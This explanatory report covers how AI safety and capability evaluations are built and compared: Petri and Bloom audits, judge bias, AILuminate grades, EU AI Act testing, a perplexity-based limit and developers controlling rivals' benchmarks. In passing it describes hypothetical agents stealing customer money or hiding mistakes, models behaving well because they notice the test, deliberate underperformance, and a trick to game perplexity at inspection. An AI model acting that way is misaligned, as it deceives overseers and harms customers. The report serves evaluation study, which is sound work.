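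Dish's setting is still partly artificial. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor makes up most tool results and can rewrite details such as the name of the agent's working folder. Dish also compares whole products. If Claude Code's instructions require its model to ask before deleting files and Codex's don't, a difference in conduct may come from that instruction. Meridian Labs recommends ordinary Petri for broad comparisons of models and Dish for assessing the threat from coding agents that people already use.

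### Equal averages and unequal dangers

Bloom's threshold matters because an average can hide severe acts. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations each with Alder and Birch, and a judge scores them from 1 (harmless) to 10 (severe):

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scoring 1 | 910 | 990 |
| Conversations scoring 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Conversations scoring 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average score** | **1.09** | **1.09** |
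| **Share scoring 7 or more** | **0%** | **1%** |

Alder flatters the shop's owner a little in 90 conversations, while Birch diverts customers' money in ten of 1,000 and behaves perfectly in the rest. The two models tie on average score, but no shop should treat them as equal. The difference in severe acts is unlikely to be chance, because if both models were equally prone to them, all ten would fall on the same model only about once in 500 comparisons.

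A shorter test might reverse the order. If each conversation with Birch has an independent 1% chance of a severe act, the chance of seeing none in 111 conversations is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. With none, Birch would average exactly 1 and look safer than Alder. Alder's clean record doesn't rule out a low rate of severe acts, since a model with a true rate of 0.3% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of committing none in 1,000 conversations.

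The tester should also look at where the ten severe acts happened. Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times and found that some elicited the behaviour nearly every time, some almost never, and others unpredictably. If all ten of Birch's thefts occurred in two scenarios where it could send money without approval, the shop could require approval. That remedy would not work if the thefts were scattered across ordinary conversations. Neither pattern shows how often Birch would steal in daily use, because the tester chose scenarios that make theft more likely.

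### Where a comparison can become unfair

A Petri audit starts every target from the same seeds, but the auditor responds to what each target says, so one target may face more skillful manipulation than another. The choice of auditor can therefore change the result. In a Bloom experiment on a Claude model instructed to become more and more cheerful, Claude Opus 4.1 as the auditor produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered model and the original. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the gap was 1 point. Opus 4.1 may be better at drawing out conduct in any model, or it may be better at doing so in other Claude models. An auditor that is especially good at drawing out bad conduct in one company's models would make that company look worse.

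Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of four Claude models on self-preference, the tendency to favour their own work, held when the test changed. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every ranking is the same and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts but only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setup, while the other three changed places.

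Models used as judges can make a comparison unfair by favouring their own answers, a bias called self-preference. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) notes that judge models show this bias whether or not their weights are public, but that outsiders have more trouble examining it in closed models, which companies can also change or retire without notice. In the Bloom tests, more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 favour itself less, mainly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Hiding the author's name prevents favouritism based on the name, though a judge might still prefer a familiar style.

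Judge models also disagree with people. Lushtaku and colleagues compared the models' choices with human votes from Arena, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the best judges reached 0.17. The researchers' own choices, on a different set of requests, reached only 0.2, so much of the disagreement reflects differences in taste. Agreement about clear harm is probably higher. On 40 transcripts that Gupta and colleagues scored by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. They acknowledge that they refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models outperform the other judges.

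The scoring criteria reflect value judgments. Anthropic thinks whistleblowing is generally inappropriate for today's AI systems, because they often misunderstand what they see and could leak private information. Someone who put more weight on preventing fraud might give a good score to a transcript in which a model reports it. If a developer trains its models to follow its own idea of good conduct and then bases a shared test on that idea, its models will tend to score well without any cheating. Petri's users can replace the default criteria, but this makes their results harder to compare with those of other users.

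One remedy is to use several models in each role. For its January 2026 comparison, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge every transcript. Each target therefore received 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were about tied for the best results, while Grok 4 deceived users more than the others.

A panel of judges reduces self-preference without removing it. If each judge scored its own company's models 0.3 points too leniently, averaging the scores of three judges would cut the advantage to 0.1 points for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, has no judge on the panel and would get no advantage. Averaging would not remove errors that all the judges share, such as scoring a tactful refusal as compliance. People have to read transcripts to find those errors, as OpenAI's staff did in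 2025.

Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders do that reading or rescore the conversations with another judge. But they can't tell from the transcripts how Birch would have behaved if asked the questions the auditor put to Alder, or why a model behaved well. When Anthropic made the temptations in its seeds less obvious, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because some of them didn't notice the opportunity.

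### The same hidden prompts for every system

AILuminate gives every system the same prompts, which avoids the problem of an auditor that adapts to each system. It comes from MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf hardware tests, and covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate speech and privacy violations. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden for the official test.

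A group of specially trained safety models checks each response against written guidelines and counts the violations. MLCommons then compares the count with that of a reference system. If the reference system broke the guidelines in 1% of 12,000 responses, or 120 times, the grades would work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | fewer than 12 |
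| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | more than 360 |

These grades are easier for a buyer to read than 38 dimensions, but they are coarse. A system with 61 violations gets the same grade as one with 179, while one with 181 drops to Fair. The grades are also relative to a set of reference models. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the reference models for version 1.0 were among the best open models with no more than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If MLCommons chose safer reference models, an unchanged system could fall from Good to Fair.

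No system earned Excellent in version 1.0. Earning that grade would require very accurate checking models, because wrongly flagging one safe response in a thousand would add about 12 false violations in 12,000 responses. The overall grade counts all violations equally, so it could hide the difference between Alder and Birch, much as an average does, although the separate grades for each hazard might reveal it.

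The grade also depends on what counts as the system being tested. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that testers can apply the benchmark to a bare model or to a product that includes filters. A mediocre model with a strict filter could outscore a better model tested without one.

MLCommons has added a companion to its AILuminate safety benchmark, a test of resistance to jailbreaks that reached version 1.0 in October 2026. The safety benchmark itself is at version 1.1, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA alongside universities and smaller organisations, so some developers help write this test too. The earlier draft, version 0.5, withheld the names of the systems it graded. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models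 earned Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested became less safe under attack.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor listed flaws that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0, and more flaws were found afterwards. AILuminate's safety benchmark sends a single prompt and grades a single response, so it can't test whether an agent that refunded a customer twice would later hide the mistake. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes separate work on a standard for agents. Until that standard exists, a shop can use AILuminate to compare what chatbots will write, but it needs something like Petri to compare what agents do with access to its money.

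## Shared measurements in laws, standards and agreements

A regulator has to specify in advance how a score determines a pass or a failure, because it must apply the same rule to every developer and defend it when one of them objects. A shop owner, by contrast, can decide alone whether an AILuminate grade of "Good" is sufficient.

### From a legal requirement to a pass mark

Suppose an invented law requires agents that handle customers' money to be "sufficiently accurate". Before a regulator can apply it to Alder, someone has to fill in five things:

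1. **Requirement:** the legal wording, here "sufficiently accurate".
2. **Measurable property:** the share of refund requests for which the agent pays the right amount to the right customer.
3. **Test:** 100 refund tasks, with a fixed scaffold and budget.
4. **Threshold:** at least 80% correct.
5. **Margin of error:** a rule for how to treat chance.

Alder gets 83 of the 100 tasks right. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, uses the same figures in an example and gives a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. Alder passes if the regulator counts only the score, but fails if the whole interval must be above 80%, because the results are also consistent with a true accuracy of 75%.

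The two rules make different mistakes. The table shows how often each would pass a model that is slightly too weak and one that is good enough:

| Rule | Correct tasks needed | Chance of passing at a true accuracy of 78% | Chance of passing at a true accuracy of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 80% | 80 | 37% | 93% |
| Whole interval above 80% | 88 | 1% | 25% |

The first rule leaves customers with the risk of a lucky sample, while the second leaves developers with the risk of an unlucky one and fails three out of four adequate models. Who should bear the risk isn't a statistical question, but a longer test reduces both kinds of mistake. If Alder had scored 83% on 700 tasks, its interval would run from just over 80% to about 86%, and it would pass under either rule. For a ceiling, such as a limit on how often an agent leaks private data, the regulator would look at the upper end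 of the interval instead.

A longer test doesn't help if the regulator has chosen the wrong property to measure. If Alder made all its errors with customers who write in Polish, its average would still be above the threshold, but the shop might be breaking a different law.

### What the EU's code requires of evaluations

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it leaves most of these steps open. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

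The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points to Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter, which requires three properties of a model evaluation. Applied to the refund test, they mean roughly this:

- **Internal validity:** the result is sound on its own terms. A scoring rule that rejects "412.5" when the target is "412.50" would violate this.
- **External validity:** the result carries over to real use. Tidy order files, or a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test, would weaken it.
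- **Reproducibility:** another tester with the same materials and conditions gets consistent results. The HELM rerun in which a new version of pandas silently picked different questions shows how easily this fails.

The appendix also calls for strong elicitation, so that a developer can't make a dangerous model look harmless by testing it badly. In many cases it calls for independent outside evaluators too. But the code doesn't list benchmarks or set pass marks. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and must include a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its tests missed some of the model's abilities. Two developers can therefore follow the code, get the same score and draw different conclusions.

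Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't have to show this in some other way.

The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

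The Commission's capacity to test models is much smaller than its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that size can't rerun every developer's tests, so it will probably depend heavily on what developers report, which makes the rules on documentation and reproducibility more important. As a first formal step, the EU's AI Office sent developers letters on 24 August titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found the requests more complicated than their title suggests.

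The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, the date is August 2028. National authorities will do much of the work of enforcing these rules, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

### COMPL-AI and the limits of a legal benchmark

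*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to turn the Act into a set of tests, and it predates the code. It starts from six broad principles behind the Act, including transparency, technical robustness and fairness, derives technical requirements from each, and links those requirements to 27 benchmarks. The researchers came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluation.

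The EU AI Act aims to prevent discrimination. COMPL-AI turns this aim into a requirement that a model treat people alike regardless of characteristics such as gender. One of its tests changes only such a characteristic and compares the model's recommendations. The test is inexpensive to run and repeatable, but a model could recommend the same films to everyone and still reject qualified women for jobs. A good result is therefore weak evidence that an employer may lawfully use the model in hiring.

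The first results, from October 2024, covered 12 models that developers have since replaced. Reuters reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. On discriminatory output, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat 0.37. The researchers concluded that developers had concentrated on capability and neglected robustness, safety and fairness. A low score didn't mean that a model had broken the law, because nobody had set a legal threshold. A high average can also hide a weakness in one area, and a developer can't make up for breaking one legal duty by doing especially well on another.

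The team later rebuilt the suite on Inspect, which makes it easier to run on new models. But changing the toolkit can by itself change a model's scores, as happened with LLaMA 65B, so the newer results aren't directly comparable with those in the 2024 table.

Benchmarks can only partly test some of the Act's duties. COMPL-AI's copyright test checks whether a model reproduces passages from particular books. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores other copyrighted works and that memorisation is hard to measure. A model might also be trained on pirated books without reproducing any of them. Other duties have nothing to do with a model's answers. Developers have to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy and, for the riskiest models, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An official can check these only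 by examining the company, so a developer whose model gets a perfect COMPL-AI score could still be violating the Act in several ways.

### Voluntary guidance and tools

Governments have also published guidance on how to run evaluations properly. NIST has a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a second draft on whole AI systems. The international network finished its guidance for outside testers in July 2026. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation maintains Moonshot, an open-source evaluation toolkit. Nobody has to use any of them:

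| | Status | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed 31 March 2026 | Practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Other types of evaluation, which NIST plans to cover separately |
| TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2) | Draft, comments closed 6 October 2026 | A four-stage method for designing one's own assessment | A common test that would make results comparable |
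| The network's guidance | Complete | Advice on setup, tuning, logging and debugging | Interpreting results, and tests of agents, safeguards and conduct |
| Moonshot | In use | Ready-made benchmarks and tools for attacking a model | Any legal meaning for its grades |

NIST AI 800-2 was still a draft when the network cited it in July. Two of the public comments on the draft are about the steps between a score and a judgement.

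Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. They recommend that testers run each task several times, reword the instructions, report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and publish transcripts. On a customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the overall scores didn't show. The researchers are promoting their own framework, and they call the findings preliminary. Still, a regulator deciding whether an agent may handle money without supervision needs this kind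 of evidence more than a more precise accuracy score.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations raise concerns about an earlier step, choosing what to measure. NFHA tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that this choice matters most, and that a technically excellent evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody decided to look for it. People checking the raw data also found invented information and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The organisations want NIST to recommend what testers should do when they find that a system causes harm. Several of their other proposals would "require" tests, which voluntary guidance can't do.

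TEVV-Athlon lets users choose what to measure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and "athlon" is borrowed from words like decathlon. An organisation sets its objectives and assembles a series of "events" that produce data on the concepts it cares about. The shop might combine a benchmark of refund tasks, a week of supervised use and a survey of customers. This would probably predict how useful Alder is to the shop better than any public leaderboard. But another shop would assemble different events, so the two couldn't pool their results, and a regulator couldn't use them to compare models.

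By contrast, the network's guidance, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), expresses the hope that agreement among government institutes will make evaluations more comparable. The network's members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan, so a national regulator could easily borrow from the guidance. It requires comparable scoring and recommends preregistration as a good practice. Preregistration means agreeing on the experiments before the test begins, which prevents a tester from choosing the threshold after seeing the score.

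It advises testers to detect badly hosted models by checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This would have exposed Pythia's empty answers. But a tester who looks for errors only when the results disagree with the developer's will tend to confirm the developer's scores.

The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it leaves out the last two steps of the refund example. A companion piece by France's evaluation institute comes closer to covering them by advising testers with limited resources to decide first which results would change the next step. The network plans to address agents next, the area where its current guidance is least adequate for the products companies now sell.

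A threshold can enter a contract through evaluation software. Moonshot packages a dataset, a metric and a prompt template as a "recipe", and groups recipes into "cookbooks". A recipe can also include a grading scale, and many give an A for scores from 80 to 100 and a B for 60 to 79. Alder's 83 would earn an A, although its interval extends well into the B range. The scale makes results easier to read, but if a procurement officer wrote "grade A required" into a contract, the cutoff for an A would become a rule that no legislator or regulator had considered.

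### When a limit depends on the measure

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold for the most advanced models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help its competitors. Under the proposal, labs would use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

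A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

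Perplexity doesn't saturate in the same way as the benchmarks that developers usually cite. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool and offers to collaborate, but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary, such a limit would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

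The incentive to rely on reinforcement learning arises because perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica points out, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, then on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where GPT-4o scored 50%, o3 would score about 90%. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but differ little on OpenAI's chart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed all the progress between them.

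*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can favour the less accurate model. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 60% every time. Its top choice is always right, and its perplexity is 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. Another model gives the correct word 95% in nine cases out of ten and 5% in the tenth. Its top choice is right only 90% of the time, but it has a better perplexity of 1.41 because its higher confidence in the nine cases outweighs its error in the tenth.

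Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Measuring it per word or per byte removes the effect of how models split text into tokens, but labs also train on different data. OpenAI's test text was a small sample, and critics suspected that its use of computer code favoured recent models, which train more on code. According to the blog post, figures from different labs needn't be comparable at first, because the trend within each lab is already informative. That is a good reason to publish the figures, but a limit shared by all labs would require measuring them on the same scale.

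Deliberately raising a model's perplexity becomes a problem only when someone gains from a bad result. Until now, labs have tried to make perplexity as low as possible. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as its developer likes. A less obvious trick is to have the model give a meaningless symbol a 10% probability at every step and reduce all the others in proportion. Each real token would then have 0.9 times its former probability, raising perplexity per token by about 11%. After the inspection, the developer could delete the symbol and restore the original model.

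A lab could also obey the perplexity limit honestly and improve its models in other ways. Ivanov estimated the effect of this using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

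That would still be a considerable slowdown, as Ivanov notes. But the 19 models come from a period without limits, when developers divided their effort between pretraining and later training as they saw fit. Under a limit, money and researchers would move to later training, and progress at equal perplexity would probably speed up. Similarly, Ivanov found that the choice of test text made little difference, but the developers in that period had nothing to gain from the choice.

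Adding other measurements, as Pachocki suggests, would make evasion harder. A capability index, for example, would reflect gains from reinforcement learning. But it would also bring back disputes about scaffolds, budgets and leaked questions, and labs might deliberately underperform to stay below the limit.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they didn't propose a number for it, a body to check it or a penalty for crossing it. Perplexity can't measure whether people can monitor a model, so labs would need a second test to tell whether a model may pass the limit.

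## When a developer controls the tools that test its rivals

OpenAI chose the text used to calculate perplexity in its chart, so a lab that adopted the chart as a common measure would also adopt that text. Many shared tests raise the same issue, because a company whose models are being ranked may also own the software that runs the test, pay for the questions or supply the model that grades the answers.

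A developer that controls the tools used to test its rivals has a conflict of interest because it has both a reason and an opportunity to tilt the results. Showing that the results are tilted takes separate evidence, usually a comparison with a setup the developer doesn't control. Results can be tilted without bad intent, because engineers tend to fix the problems they personally run into.

### Six kinds of control

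Suppose Alder's developer has some control over the bookkeeping benchmark on which Alder competes with Birch:

| What Alder's developer controls | How it could change the ranking | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| The toolkit | It is slow to repair faults in the connection to Birch | Failed requests in the logs, and the dates of repairs |
| The writing of the benchmark | It picks the kinds of task that Alder handles well | Different results on other bookkeeping tests |
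| The funding | It influences the subject, the timing of results or which errors get corrected | A published contract, if there is one |
| Early access to the questions | It trains Alder on them, or uses them to choose between versions of Alder | A higher score on questions it has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't |
| The default scaffold | It adds features that only Alder can use well | A different gap when both models run in other scaffolds |
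| The judge model | The judge is lenient towards Alder's style | A different gap when other judges or people grade the same answers |

A developer can reverse a close ranking just by neglecting its toolkit. If Birch would solve 72% of the tasks and Alder 70%, but 3% of Birch's requests fail because of a faulty connection, Birch scores 0.97 × 72%, or 69.8%, and drops to second place. The failed requests would appear in the logs. If the toolkit is open source, readers could also check its public history to see whether repairs for rival models took longer.

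A developer that chooses the test questions can put its own model at a disadvantage. Benchmark writers often discard questions that current models answer correctly. If Alder's developer used Alder for this filtering, it would keep the questions Alder got wrong and give Birch an advantage. Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI tested Claude models with prompts that people had written to defeat OpenAI's models. Outsiders can account for this bias only if the developer explains how it chose the questions.

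Funding is the hardest influence to trace. If a sponsor pays for a mathematics benchmark and nobody pays for one on law, readers can't tell from the logs or scores that a law benchmark is missing.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI had two kinds of control over FrontierMath, funding and early access to the questions. Epoch AI announced this benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and had to avoid discussing the problems by email or in online editors. Many people assumed no AI company could see them.

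On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its model o3, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that many contributors had not known about this support. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

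The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but told only some of them. Its associate director Tamay Besiroglu apologised in the forum and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency.

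Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader urged Epoch AI to get that in writing. A mathematician who had contributed to the benchmark replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, because outsiders would struggle to check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

OpenAI had reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on held-out problems. Epoch AI's own tests later gave different results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the results may differ because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, or because it tested o3 on an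 earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The difference is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions.

The held-out problems provide a more direct check. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 problems in the three easier tiers but had solutions to only 237. In the hardest tier, Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro:

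| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The 10-point difference in the first row is in the direction a leak would cause, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

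These results don't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. Tier 4 has so few problems that the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so a leak worth 15 or 20 points could easily go unnoticed. The held-out problems may also be easier. Results from other companies' models would help settle this. If those models also did 30 points better on the held-out part, that part is probably just easier. If they did 45 points better, GPT-5.4 Pro would have done about 15 points better on the problems OpenAI had seen than their difficulty explains.

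Held-out problems also don't address an objection several people raised in the forum. OpenAI could run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep the training methods that raised the score, without training on the problems. If this made its models better at mathematics in general, their scores on the held-out problems would rise too. The ranking would be accurate, but OpenAI would have had a tool its rivals lacked for improving its models, much like a developer that can test many private variants on Arena.

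### Correcting the answer key

Sponsors may also have some influence over corrections. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a true rate of 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

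A developer with access to the solutions could skew such a revision by checking only the problems its own model got "wrong". It would find the errors that lowered its model's score and miss those where its model's answer matched a faulty solution. An auditor can prevent this by checking every problem, or a random sample, without knowing how any model answered.

There is no evidence that anything like this happened to FrontierMath. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the revised Tier 4 with 88%, so OpenAI's funding and access didn't keep a rival out of first place.

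Epoch AI changed the terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for these problems, it offers anyone paid access to the programs that check solutions, and promises that access will be uniform, with no exclusive deals. A small lab may still be unable to afford the fee, but a sponsor can no longer buy access that its rivals can't have.

### Google DeepMind and the Epoch index

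Epoch AI's capabilities index also began with research funded by a developer, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes the method as a joint project with Google DeepMind's researchers. But Epoch AI has full rights over the index, so Google DeepMind has no power over it comparable to OpenAI's right to decide who may see the FrontierMath problems it commissioned.

The index also lets outsiders check more. A sponsor could influence it by suggesting benchmarks its own models do well on. For example, more tests of image understanding would probably raise the scores of Gemini models. But an outsider can remove such tests from the published data, rerun the code and see whether the ranking changes. Anthropic has already adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

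In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. This is only weak evidence that the sponsor had no influence, because Google's models might have ranked even lower without such influence. The open code and data are a better reason to trust the index.

Epoch AI has worked for several competing developers. Its *Funders* page lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. One of the OpenAI projects is a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. The page doesn't give amounts for these projects, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on any one developer. The largest donation listed is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares. It says it looks for full editorial independence, among other things, when choosing partners, and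 it promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access.

### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Promptfoo is an evaluation toolkit that companies mostly use to test their own applications. A shop could use it to send 50 customer questions to three models, compare the answers and try to trick each model into revealing private data. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

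Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had already used the toolkit, that 130,000 used it each month, and that its customers included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. They promised to keep it open source and continue supporting a diverse range of providers and models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) notes that the companies didn't disclose the terms of the deal.

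The announcement said the purchase still had to meet the usual closing conditions. A copy of the project's front page has an update dated 16 March saying that Promptfoo has joined OpenAI, so the purchase appears to have closed within a week. The current front page describes Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI". The licence still lets anyone copy and change the code, and the project description still lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

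In June, OpenAI announced that it was ending Evals, its evaluation product. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the shutdown for 30 November and directed users to a guide for moving to Promptfoo. The guide describes how to rebuild each test by hand as a file that users can keep with their own code. In the guide, OpenAI (2026) warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and advises users to check any judge model before relying on it. A company that moves therefore can't safely compare its new scores with its old ones.

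Moving from Evals to Promptfoo reduces OpenAI's control over users' testing in one respect, because they can run Promptfoo on their own computers and read its code, whereas they managed their Evals tests and results on OpenAI's platform. But OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo increased its control over testing by people who already used the toolkit to compare OpenAI's models with others, since one of the companies they are comparing now owns it.

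The default judge model is the most obvious possible source of bias. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* page explains that the default depends on the user's access keys. It is GPT-5 with an OpenAI key, a Claude model with an Anthropic key, and Gemini with a Google key. Someone comparing all three companies' models has all three keys. The page doesn't specify which judge is used in that case, but it lists OpenAI first and elsewhere calls GPT-5 the default, so GPT-5 probably grades all the models. This would give OpenAI's models an advantage if GPT-5 favours answers in its own style, as judge models often do.

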